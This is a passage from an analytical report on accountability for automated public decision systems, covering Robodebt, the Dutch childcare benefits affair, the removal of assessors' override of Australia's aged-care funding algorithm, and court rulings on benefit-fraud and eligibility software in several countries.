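That recipient was Madeleine Masterton, who had sued in the Federal Court in February 2019. The department recalculated her debt five days later. The commission found that the government's strategy was to avoid any ruling on averaging, and the government took similar steps when Deanna Amato sued in June. But officials could not ask a judge to leave out the section on legality, as they could the Ombudsman, and government lawyers recommended getting the opinion of the Solicitor-General, the country's second law officer.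 Human Services took five months to brief him. His opinion arrived on 24 September 2019, and the minister received it on 29 October. The litigation led the government to announce on 19 November, before the court had decided the issue, that it would no longer raise debts on averages alone.

Cabinet could not check information that officials withheld from it. The tribunal decided individual cases correctly, but the government could limit the wider effect of its decisions. The Ombudsman investigated at the right time but had incomplete evidence. Only the Federal Court could settle the legal question through a process that the government could not manage in private, but someone had to be willing to sue. The royal commission came last, in 2022, and only after an election had replaced the government responsible.

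### Redress and sanctions in Australia

The settlement approved in June 2021 required the government to pay A$112 million, mostly as interest on money it had taken, and to stop pursuing the invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The sum, which included legal costs, was in addition to refunds and was spread over some 400,000 people. More than half received less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second claim, which relied on what the royal commission had uncovered about officials' knowledge.

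Individual officials have faced few consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left. The royal commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a new federal watchdog. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the anti-corruption commission first declined to investigate, partly because it could not impose sanctions. It reversed that decision and began investigating in April 2025.

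The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its Robodebt findings in March 2026. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, the only politician in the group according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions made to the investigation are not admissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was not strong enough.

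By Bovens's definition this was still accountability, but it came more than ten years after the first legal warning. The institutional changes may prove more useful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing first-tier welfare decisions that settle important points of law, letting independent experts examine business rules and algorithms, and legally requiring public servants to assist the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on Cabinet proposals and dealings with the Ombudsman.

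### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents who use registered childcare receive an allowance that covers much of the cost. The tax authority pays it in advance based on an estimate and settles the account later, so even honest parents often have to repay some of it. From about 2013, after a widely reported fraud by gangs who claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarian residents, ministers and members of parliament demanded a much tougher approach.

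People outside the Netherlands often describe what followed as a scandal about an algorithm. The algorithm was a learned model that the tax authority used from 2013 to score applications by their risk of containing errors. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported that, until October 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant held Dutch nationality. The regulator called this unlawful and discriminatory, since eligibility for the allowance did not depend on being Dutch. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held dual-nationality records for 1.4 million people that it should have deleted years earlier. In 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) added that officials who received a high-scoring file had no information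 about why it had scored highly.

But a parent could not lose money because of a risk score alone. Once an official had opened her file, the outcome depended on the law and how the authority applied it. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If a mother received €10,000 in a year, had to pay €1,000 of the bill herself and could prove she had paid only €800, the authority reclaimed the full €10,000 rather than an amount in proportion to the missing €200. A parent with a few missing receipts could end up owing several years of childcare benefits at once.

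Officials made this worse. In 2014 they suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it, without first establishing whether each family had done anything wrong. Investigators, not the risk model, started that case. In *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("Fair play, not power play", 2017), the National Ombudsman found that the authority had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness, and recommended compensation. In other cases, the authority recorded parents as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", often on very little evidence, and then refused them the affordable payment plans that other debtors could get.

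The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, allowed this to continue for years. It held that the legislation required full recovery and overturned lower-court rulings that took a milder reading. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the authority could consider whether full recovery was proportionate, although Parliament had not amended the relevant provisions. In a 2021 review of its case law, the court acknowledged that it should have changed course sooner.

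Asking what would have happened without each of these elements helps to separate them. If the authority had chosen files at random, different parents would have lost everything, and fewer of them would have been foreigners. If the law had allowed proportionate recovery, a biased model would still have sent more foreign parents to be checked, which is unfair, but most of them would have lost an afternoon to paperwork and perhaps a few hundred euros. The model helped to decide who suffered. Strict recovery determined how much, and it harmed many families whom the model had never selected. The affair is therefore better evidence about severe law and deferential courts than about machine learning. (SyRI, a separate Dutch system that linked data to detect welfare fraud, raised the question of opaque risk scores more directly.)

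### How the Dutch parliament found out

In the Dutch affair, as in Robodebt, officials received a warning and did not act on it. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers set her memo aside, and parliament did not see it until 2020. In the meantime the government gave members of parliament incomplete answers, and parents who asked for their own files received blacked-out pages.

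Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for some of the parents, had been fighting their cases since 2014. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept questioning the government, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. Oversight again depended on complaints, and it succeeded because a few people persisted. Parliament then set up a committee to question ministers and officials under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", December 2020), concluded that the treatment of parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, ministers and the courts, as well as parliament itself for passing laws that left no room for individual circumstances.

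The Dutch government resigned on 15 January 2021. Few automated systems, if any, have been followed by a heavier political sanction, but the resignation had limited effect. An election was due two months later, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party won it and he returned to lead another coalition. Prosecutors had already declined to charge the tax authority because Dutch law gives the state immunity when it carries out government tasks. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry published *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") in February 2024. Like the first, it found that parliament, government and the courts had all failed, and it warned that something similar could happen again.

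Compensation has been slow and expensive. In December 2020 the government promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, whatever the original debt. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the claims agency had accepted more than 40,000 of them. Many had lost more than the standard payment because they were forced to sell their homes or their careers were cut short, and they have to prove those losses in a further procedure. The cost has reached billions of euros, far more than the authority could have hoped to recover.

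| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | July 2015 with staff, July 2016 online | Risk model and tougher enforcement from 2013 |
| Early warnings | Internal legal advice, 2014; tribunal ruling, March 2017 | Objections from parents, 2014; internal legal memo, March 2017; Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019, when the Council of State ended automatic full recovery |
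| Main inquiries | Royal commission, July 2023 | Parliamentary committees, December 2020 and February 2024 |

The delays were similar in both countries, but different forums caused them. The Australian tribunal interpreted the law correctly, but its decisions did not apply widely enough. The highest Dutch court, whose rulings did apply widely, got the law wrong for years. The Dutch Ombudsman reached the right conclusion but could only make recommendations, while his Australian counterpart was deceived. In both countries, an agency received a correct legal analysis from inside government and could keep it from everyone else.

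### What the inquiries cannot show

Both governments held inquiries because the harm had already become a scandal. The reports therefore cannot show whether other schemes did similar damage that stayed hidden, and they do not cover cases where a complaint fixed the problem early enough that no inquiry was needed.

The exposed cases may also be unusual because they involved demands for money. Such a demand gives victims a document, a figure to dispute and a strong reason to find other people with the same letter. People whom a system wrongly leaves off a list for help have nothing to compare, so hidden failures could involve far more lost benefits and services than these two affairs suggest.

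An inquiry also cannot test what would have happened under the same policy without software. The Australian commission thought that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm, and it had good evidence, including that staff saw the errors and could not stop them. But Australian ministers were promising savings and talking tough about welfare fraud before anybody built the system, and Dutch officials stopped benefits for whole groups of families without using a model. Harsh governments may be more likely to automate enforcement. Comparing similar agencies that adopted software at different times would help separate the effects of software from those of harsh policy, but neither country's inquiries attempted this.

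Inquiries are better at establishing what individuals knew, because they have emails and sworn testimony to draw on. But they work with hindsight, and capable investigators can disagree. The royal commission thought the conduct of six people deserved a corruption investigation, and the investigators found that two of them had acted corruptly.

Both schemes also relied heavily on ordinary state force. Australia sent private debt collectors after recipients and paid them a commission on what they recovered. It could also take money from tax refunds and benefit payments and stop people with debts from leaving the country. In 2018 the responsible minister approved wider use of travel bans, commenting, "We can go harder with this measure." The Dutch state seized parents' wages and withheld their later benefits. Robodebt and the childcare affair are evidence that accountability can fail for years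 while its institutions remain open, but in both cases the state used traditional means to collect the money.

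## An ombudsman's investigation of an algorithm that assessors could not overrule

Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much help at home the Australian government will fund for an older person who can no longer manage alone. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers but cannot change the result. Unlike Robodebt, the method has a basis in legislation. It also decides what people receive, not what they owe, so the government has needed no debt collectors. Critics noticed the problem much sooner than they had with Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had been misled by officials over Robodebt, reported on the new system within a year of its launch.

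### From an interview to a funding level

The Support at Home program uses software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The assessor asks about a person's physical, cognitive and social needs, using up to 11 established clinical questionnaires where relevant. Based on the answers, one algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*.

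The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), released under freedom of information, describes the calculation in three steps. The algorithm first classifies what the person can do, then how far their needs are already being met, for instance by a husband or wife. It then adjusts for "compounding factors" that make the person's case more complex than that of someone with similar abilities. The national audit office (ANAO) calls this a "rules-based algorithm" in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, and the Aged Care Rules 2025 spell out the first two steps. The third uses regression equations, formulas whose weights statisticians normally estimate from past cases. The tool is therefore a rule-based system with a statistical component, though it is much simpler than most machine learning, and anybody who had the equations could work out a result by hand.

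A one-level mistake is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, depending on where it falls on the scale. A formal review can take up to 90 days, so a person placed one level too low could go without roughly A$1,300 to A$4,900 of care while waiting.

Assessors can also type free-text notes, but the algorithm does not use them. Suppose a daughter explains that her mother copes well with the stairs but keeps leaving the gas on. If none of the fixed questions picks this up, it can affect the plan for spending the money but not the amount. Assessors have less chance of noticing such problems by telephone. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026 that about 24 per cent of assessments took place that way.

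### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool during its trials. Officials told the Senate hearing that the decision to remove that power came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about 18 months before the program began. Greg Pugh, the responsible official, was asked who had made the decision and replied that it was "made by government".

Several critics say the government acted against expert advice, but they seldom identify it. One relevant document is a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run a new classification system for a period before using it to determine funding. It also urged the department not to rely solely on its opinion, and said its review did not cover whether the tool worked well enough to be used without a human decision-maker. Some of the data were limited. Fewer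 than 3 per cent of participants completed the incontinence or depression scales, probably because most did not need them, and few took the cognition tests in the first half of the trial. None of this amounts to advice to keep the override, but the government settled a question that the reviewers had left open.

Lynda Henderson, a member of the group that helped to design the tool, made a clearer objection. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr quotes her as saying that the worst thing the government did "was to disallow assessors to override it". She did not object to the questions, but she considered the scoring of the answers simplistic. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) describes her as an aged care consultant, but a reader's comment below the article says she joined the group because she had cared for her partner. If so,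 her account is good evidence of what the group thought it was building, but weaker evidence that the scoring is wrong.

Department officials conceded that there had been no consultation on the final algorithm, according to The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Aged Care Guide reports that the department did not consult providers or consumer advocates before removing the override. This resembles the lack of public procedure that Citron described in American benefits systems, although here ministers made the choice and programmers carried it out.

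The department planned to brief assessment organisations in calls on 31 October 2025, the day before launch. It planned to say, as a key message, that a new edition of the manual would "clarify" when assessors could override the algorithm. The questions and answers it drafted for the calls were more direct. One began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and the suggested reply was that the algorithm was based on data from over 22,000 assessments. Another answer confirmed there would be no exception for First Nations people.

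The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it to recommend end-of-life care, a nursing home or certain short-term programs. An assessor could presumably have used it to move somebody from level 3 to level 4, but the manual now forbade this, and the department planned to monitor overrides through its contracts with the organisations that employ assessors. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years. The department promised a "supportive and educational approach", and nothing in the papers suggests that anyone threatened an assessor, but employers with large government contracts have a reason to do what the department expects even without threats.

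After the interview, an official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if they could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, another official, replied that the decision was "to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers accurately described the person. By that description, the delegate judges only the inputs, and the level of funding is set automatically in the delegate's name.

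### The case for consistency

The government's main reason for the change was that assessors had been inconsistent. Pugh told the Senate that under the old program people with similar clinical needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20 to 25 per cent of packages at level four, then the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60 per cent. Recipients had also accumulated A$4 billion in unspent funds, which he took as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

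This is inconclusive evidence of the kind of variation that *Noise* describes. Some of the difference between jurisdictions may reflect older or sicker populations, and people may leave money unspent because they cannot find a provider. The department would need to show that different assessors reached different results when assessing the same person.

The argument from scarcity seems stronger. An assessor who has spent three hours in someone's home has good reason to be generous, and few people will complain that they got too much help. If the budget is fixed, a higher level for one person can mean a longer wait for another. At the end of June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of reporting by the broadcaster ABC. The minister for aged care,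 Sam Rae, said an override would cost A$6 billion to A$11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. Even if each override added A$20,000 a year to a person's package, A$6 billion would pay for 300,000 overrides for one year, and only about 390,000 people were on ongoing packages. The estimate would be easier to believe if it covered many years.

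A tool can also be consistent and still be wrong, for example if it underestimates the needs of everyone with a particular disease. The government implicitly accepted this when it created a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a progressive and fatal condition that the general scoring had handled badly.

As a middle course, the department could have let assessors override the result with written reasons, then published how often each organisation did so. This would have exposed the generous assessors and recorded the cases where clinicians thought the tool was failing. Without such a record, officials at the April hearing could not say how often delegates had challenged an outcome.

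### What 989 requests for review reveal

An older person who disagrees with the result can ask the department for a review within 28 days of receiving the notice. Aged Care Guide reports 989 such requests from the program's start to early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system, roughly a tenfold rise in the monthly rate. Automation did not stop people from complaining, though some of the increase may reflect anger about a new program that also changed what they paid.

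The department had finalised 606 of the requests by then:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in these categories | 65 |
| **Total finalised** | **606** |

Reviewers decided at least 224 cases on the merits, affirming 92 decisions and changing 132, or 59 per cent. If they also decided the 65 unexplained cases on the merits, the share changed could be anywhere from 46 to 68 per cent. Dividing by all 606 instead gives 22 per cent, which is much more favourable to the tool but counts every withdrawn request as if the original decision had survived a challenge. Pugh's earlier figures, 24 changes among 181 finalised reviews, need the same caution.

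None of these percentages is the tool's error rate, because the people who asked for a review are a poor sample of everyone assessed. Those who thought their result was roughly right had no reason to ask. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, the 132 changes would be about one in 900 assessments over the seven months. The 59 per cent figure comes from the same 132 cases, so the choice of figure can make the tool look much better or worse.

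The reviews may also have tested something other than the algorithm. Some changes probably corrected answers that assessors had entered wrongly. A reviewer bound by the same Rules as the assessor might also have to affirm a result that both thought clinically wrong. To find the real error rate, independent clinicians would need to assess a random sample of people without knowing the tool's results, then compare their assessments with those results. This still wouldn't show whether the funded care kept people well, and Hindustan Times found no public evidence on that.

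### The Ombudsman's findings

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened his investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) gives the main reasons. The law did not let assessors replace a result they judged clinically inappropriate, and the public could not find an adequate explanation of how the system turned answers into results. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on explaining automated decisions and opening their rules to scrutiny, the other on having a body to monitor and audit them.

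Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a departmental official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both statements can be true, because the department could read its own regression equations but had left them out of the Rules, so a claimant's family could not check the third step. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

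In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and the assessments of 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that this work concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, relaying the Guardian, adds that government information had given the impression that the trials and consultations covered the current model. The department had also not verified that all assessors held the clinical qualifications their work required, which weakens its case because it had presented skilled interviewing as the safeguard. This also complicates the case for letting assessors override the tool, since an unqualified assessor's judgement may be no better than the tool's.

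Anderson's harshest criticism was about the law. Orange City Life reports that he thought officials had failed to understand important parts of the legal framework they had created, and perhaps still didn't understand them. The released papers give some idea of how this could happen. Less than two weeks before launch, officials were still exchanging example scenarios for guidance on the tool's results, and one warned that some draft instructions had an "authority issue". The department has blacked out most of that exchange.

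SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman faulted the department for making too little use of the complaints it received to detect malfunctions. In one complaint, a family said that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. The investigation is strong evidence that people could not properly contest the priority algorithm's results. It does not show how often those results were wrong, because it neither tested whether they were clinically correct nor estimated the number of errors, and a single complaint cannot establish how common errors are.

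### A Senate majority without a law

The Senate had acted before the Ombudsman reported. Canberra Daily's *Pocock calls for home aged care reforms* (2026) reported that by April 2026 nearly two-thirds of senators were calling for urgent changes to Support at Home. On 2 July the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, opposed only by the governing Labor party. Senator Anne Ruston of the opposition had introduced it with the Greens and Pocock. The bill would also require notices to explain how the tool had been used, and would let anyone assessed since November 2025 seek a reassessment. According to Aged Care Insite, assessors could step in when they thought the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. An override that can only raise a result would cost more than one that can also lower it, so ministers had some reason to worry about the bill's cost, whether or not their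 figures were right.

The bill also had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority and could decline to bring it to a vote. The Australian Greens' *Labor humiliation* (2026) reports that on 18 August, the day after a television investigation by *Four Corners*, the Senate backed a motion demanding that the government abolish the tool. Such motions do not bind the government. In November a Senate committee published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow an override at the point of assessment. Labor senators reserved their position until the final report, and the committee extended its inquiry to November 2027.

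The government gave way in stages. In June it allowed assessors to correct genuine errors in a completed assessment, which had previously required a formal review. In July Rae promised that delegates would be able to refer difficult cases to the System Governor, the head of the department, who would have discretion over the result. He expected this to help only a "small number of people". In October the government confirmed a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to begin in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027. But it only "noted" the Ombudsman's recommendation that delegates themselves be able to substitute a decision. The new route leaves exceptions to the head of the department that runs the tool, and as Rae described it, the delegate starts the process, not the older person. Anderson doubted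 this would be enough.

One reading of these events is that a government lawfully and peacefully removed an important way to contest an assessment, using a budget decision, a set of rules and a new edition of a manual. People kept their right to a review, but the assessor who had met them could no longer correct a bad result on the day. No one had to silence an assessor or close a tribunal. Unlike in Robodebt, the state did not use force against the people affected, because it could simply provide less care.

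On the other reading, democratic oversight worked. Newspapers reported the problem, hundreds of people sought reviews, and the Ombudsman and a majority of the Senate took up their case within a year. The government then conceded several points it had resisted. Robodebt's online system ran for more than three years before the government stopped raising debts on averages alone.

Both readings are largely right, because the institutions that reacted could demand answers but not change the decision. The press could embarrass the minister, the Ombudsman could investigate and make recommendations, and the Senate could pass a bill but not enact it alone. In Bovens's terms, the government informed its forums, answered some of their questions and faced political consequences, but assessors still could not override the algorithm when the Senate committee reported in November.

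A court may also have fewer grounds to intervene than it did in Robodebt, where the calculation was unlawful. If the tool follows the Rules correctly, the level it assigns may be lawful even if it is clinically wrong. A claimant would have to show that the tool departs from the Rules or that the Rules are invalid, and Anderson's remarks about the legal framework suggest that someone might bring such a challenge.

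A government with a majority in the lower house could have resisted the Senate just as firmly over a paper form, so automation does not explain the deadlock. But it helps to explain how one decision could remove the discretion of every assessor in the country at once. With a paper scale, ministers would have had to rely on thousands of assessors to add up the points honestly, and some would have rounded up. Assessors can still describe a person's difficulties generously when entering the answers, much as the front-line staff in Zouridis and colleagues' review kept some discretion through data entry. But until October 2026 they had no published equations from which to work out which answers would affect the result.

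## What courts have decided, and how late

In the dispute over Australian home care, neither the Ombudsman nor the Senate could make the government change its software. A court, by contrast, can bar an agency from using a system, order it to release the code or make it pay damages. Between 2018 and 2025, judges in Arkansas, Michigan, the Netherlands, Spain and South Africa all ruled against governments over software that decided on benefits or looked for benefit fraud. Their rulings are good evidence of what people could contest, on what grounds and after how long, but weaker evidence of how often the software was wrong, because judges could usually decide the cases without establishing that.

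### Arkansas and the missing notice

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how much help disabled people should get at home with tasks such as dressing and bathing. The help came through Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services began to set the hours with a formula called Resource Utilization Groups, according to its *Court Ordered Information*. As Midpage (2017) summarises the case, the formula put each person in a tier with a fixed number of hours, and nurses lost their discretion. The people who sued alleged that it had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

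The claimants could hardly dispute a formula that the department itself struggled to explain. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the claimants' lawyers, describes a 16-page algorithm and reports that the director in charge and his senior staff testified that they did not understand it. The challenges therefore focused on how the department had introduced the change. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department had not given people adequate notice of the new way of setting their hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016).

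In January 2017 seven people sued in a state court. They argued that the department had kept the algorithm from public view when it made the rule, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017). Within two weeks the court temporarily stopped the department from reassessing them and cutting their hours. The order protected only those seven of the roughly 8,000 people in the programme. The court did not bar the algorithm for everyone until 14 May 2018, when it found that the department's public notice did not mention the algorithm's specific nature and significance.

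Citron had described the same fault in other American benefits systems. In Arkansas the duty to give public notice still worked, at least for people with lawyers to enforce it, and the judge did not need to understand the 16 pages.

That same week the department proposed an emergency rule that would let it use the algorithm without public notice. The judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, the Associated Press (2018) reported. In April 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned the contempt order. One dissenting judge wrote that the department seemed to have got round the ruling by "running to the legislature", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The court also dismissed the department's appeal as moot, because the department had by then properly adopted a new rule and the lower court had lifted its ban (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*,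 2019). The lower court had ruled on the public notice, not on whether people were getting enough hours, so the department could fix the fault by following the proper procedure.

### Michigan and the right to claim damages

Michigan had already admitted some of its mistakes in using MiDAS, its system for detecting unemployment fraud, and had returned the money. The courts had to decide whether the state also owed people damages for taking the money without a proper hearing.

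The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) recounts how the state's unemployment agency told one claimant, Grant Bauserman, in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015. The agency did not declare its findings "null and void" until September 2015, three weeks after he sued, and it then returned the money.

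The agency sent its messages to an online account that Teddy Broe no longer used because his benefits had stopped, so he did not protest at first. By the time he wrote to the agency, he owed more than $8,000 including penalties and interest. The agency took his tax refunds and rejected his appeal as late, then reversed itself in November 2015. Its own reviews cleared Bauserman after about 10 months and Broe after about 16. A person who gave up after the first rejection might never have had a review.

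Bauserman filed his case on behalf of everyone in the same position. The state argued, among other things, that he and the others had sued too late. They had six months to file, and the courts disagreed about whether that period began with the agency's first finding or on the day it took the money. In 2017 an appeal court ruled for the state. In 2019 the Supreme Court counted from the day the agency took the money, which meant that Bauserman and Broe had sued in time but a third man, Karl Williams, had not.

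In July 2022 the same court ruled, by four votes to three, that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights unless the constitution left enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already existed. Two of the dissenting judges thought that only the legislature could create such a claim.

According to *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*, an account of the case by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group, the decision reaches beyond unemployment benefits and allows damages in most cases where a state officer violates someone's rights under the state constitution. But after nearly seven years, Bauserman had established only that he could seek damages. The judges had assumed for the sake of argument that the claimants' allegations were true, as courts do at this stage, and they sent the case back for further proceedings.

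### Two systems that outsiders could not inspect

The Dutch government used SyRI to pick out people to investigate for benefit and tax fraud. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that the system linked records from several public bodies and could draw on 17 categories of data, including work, housing, taxes and fines. A risk model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. If a person's total passed a threshold and analysts did not dismiss the case as a false alarm, the government could send a "risk report" on that person to the participating bodies. By the time of the hearing, the government had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas.

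A person could be the subject of such a report for two years without knowing it. The government had to announce each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell the people whose data it used. People could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but they would first have to suspect that it might. This largely explains why organisations brought the case. Civil rights groups and a trade union led it with two well-known writers, whose claims the court declared inadmissible.

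The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared existing records, but it would not disclose the model, arguing that fraudsters could then adapt their behaviour. The court said it therefore could not check this description. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to link data, and it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anybody. But it ruled that the law on SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because neither the judges nor the people affected could verify that the system was proportionate and free of bias. The judges did not decide whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EU's top court has since interpreted Article 22 broadly in its SCHUFA ruling.

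The ruling removed SyRI's legal basis with respect to the successful organisations and the people they represented. The court refused to order the release of the risk models because the claimants could pursue that in an administrative court, so they won without finding out how the system worked. The court also left in place a more general power for agencies to exchange data.

In Spain, the journalism and transparency foundation Civio won a nearly opposite ruling. Spanish electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether a customer qualifies for a discount for vulnerable households. The company enters the customer's details, and the program reports that the customer qualifies, doesn't qualify, or couldn't be checked. In *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) points out that a refusal comes without specific reasons and that the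 customer has no separate way to learn them.

Civio asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision, in 2021 and 2024. The government argued that an attacker could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to reach linked databases, including records of disability and domestic violence. It also argued that BOSCO was merely a tool, and that anyone could still challenge the resulting decision in court.

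This second argument would be strong if customers received reasons. The Supreme Court held that the program in effect made the decision, and that without reasons, people had trouble complaining and errors were harder to detect. A mistake in the program would also recur in every similar case. An official description of how BOSCO worked could not replace the code because it could not show whether the instructions matched the law. The court thought that the government had described the security risk too vaguely and that openness could help make software safer. On 11 September 2025, it ordered the government to hand over the code.

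Civio (2025) called the decision a giant step towards algorithmic transparency. The court weighed the interests in this case and said only that transparency may sometimes require access to code, which is narrower than a general right to public code. The decision also did not directly help any household that BOSCO had wrongly refused. If Civio finds a mistake, somebody must still get the agency to correct it and trace the people affected.

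### A South African grant with only an online door

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant, a group the government put at about 18.3 million. The grant is now worth R370 a month (about US$23). Software checks applicants' bank accounts and government databases. According to the legal scholar Mark Gaffley in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and often treated the software's result as final. People could appeal only online.

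The bank check could count any deposit as income. If a man's sister sent him money to buy medicine for their mother, he might lose the grant. An official looking at his statement could have asked him about the payment.

Gaffley reports that the number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, which he blames on the new application process. That process may well have excluded a great many people, but the totals alone don't show how many were wrongly refused and how many had found work or stopped applying.

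The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. They argued that the process irrationally and unfairly denied help to millions of people with a legal right to it. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. This ruling dealt more with the substance of the rules than the Arkansas ruling did, because better public notice would not stop loans from being counted as income. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case on 25 August 2026, 19 months after the ruling and more than six years after the grant began.

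### Where the years went

| System | In use from | Challenge began | Ruling | Years from use to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas home care formula | January 2016 | January 2017 | May 2018 | 2.4 |
| South African relief grant | May 2020 | July 2023 | January 2025 | 4.7 |
| SyRI | January 2014 | March 2018 | February 2020 | 6.1 |
| BOSCO | October 2017 | November 2018 | September 2025 | 7.9 |
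| MiDAS | 2013 | September 2015 | July 2022 | About 9 |

Some of the starting dates are approximate. SyRI's is the date legislation gave it a legal basis, although the Dutch government had used it or its forerunners in earlier projects. BOSCO's is the date of the ministerial order that set out the check, and MiDAS's is the year from which Ng counts false accusations. The Arkansas figure would be less than a year if the count ended at the federal ruling on notice.

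The delays had different causes. SyRI ran on its new legal basis for more than four years before anybody sued, and the South African grant ran for more than three. This fits the claim that automation can reduce complaints, though organisations also need time to raise money and collect evidence. In Michigan and Spain the challengers acted fairly quickly, but their disputes then lasted almost seven years. Most of the argument in Michigan was about filing deadlines and damages. Those questions would have been just as difficult if clerks had taken the tax refunds, so automation didn't make the courts slow. But it may have let the state accuse far more people before the courts ruled.

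Like the schemes that led to inquiries, these five cases are a selected sample, so they can't tell us how long people usually wait.

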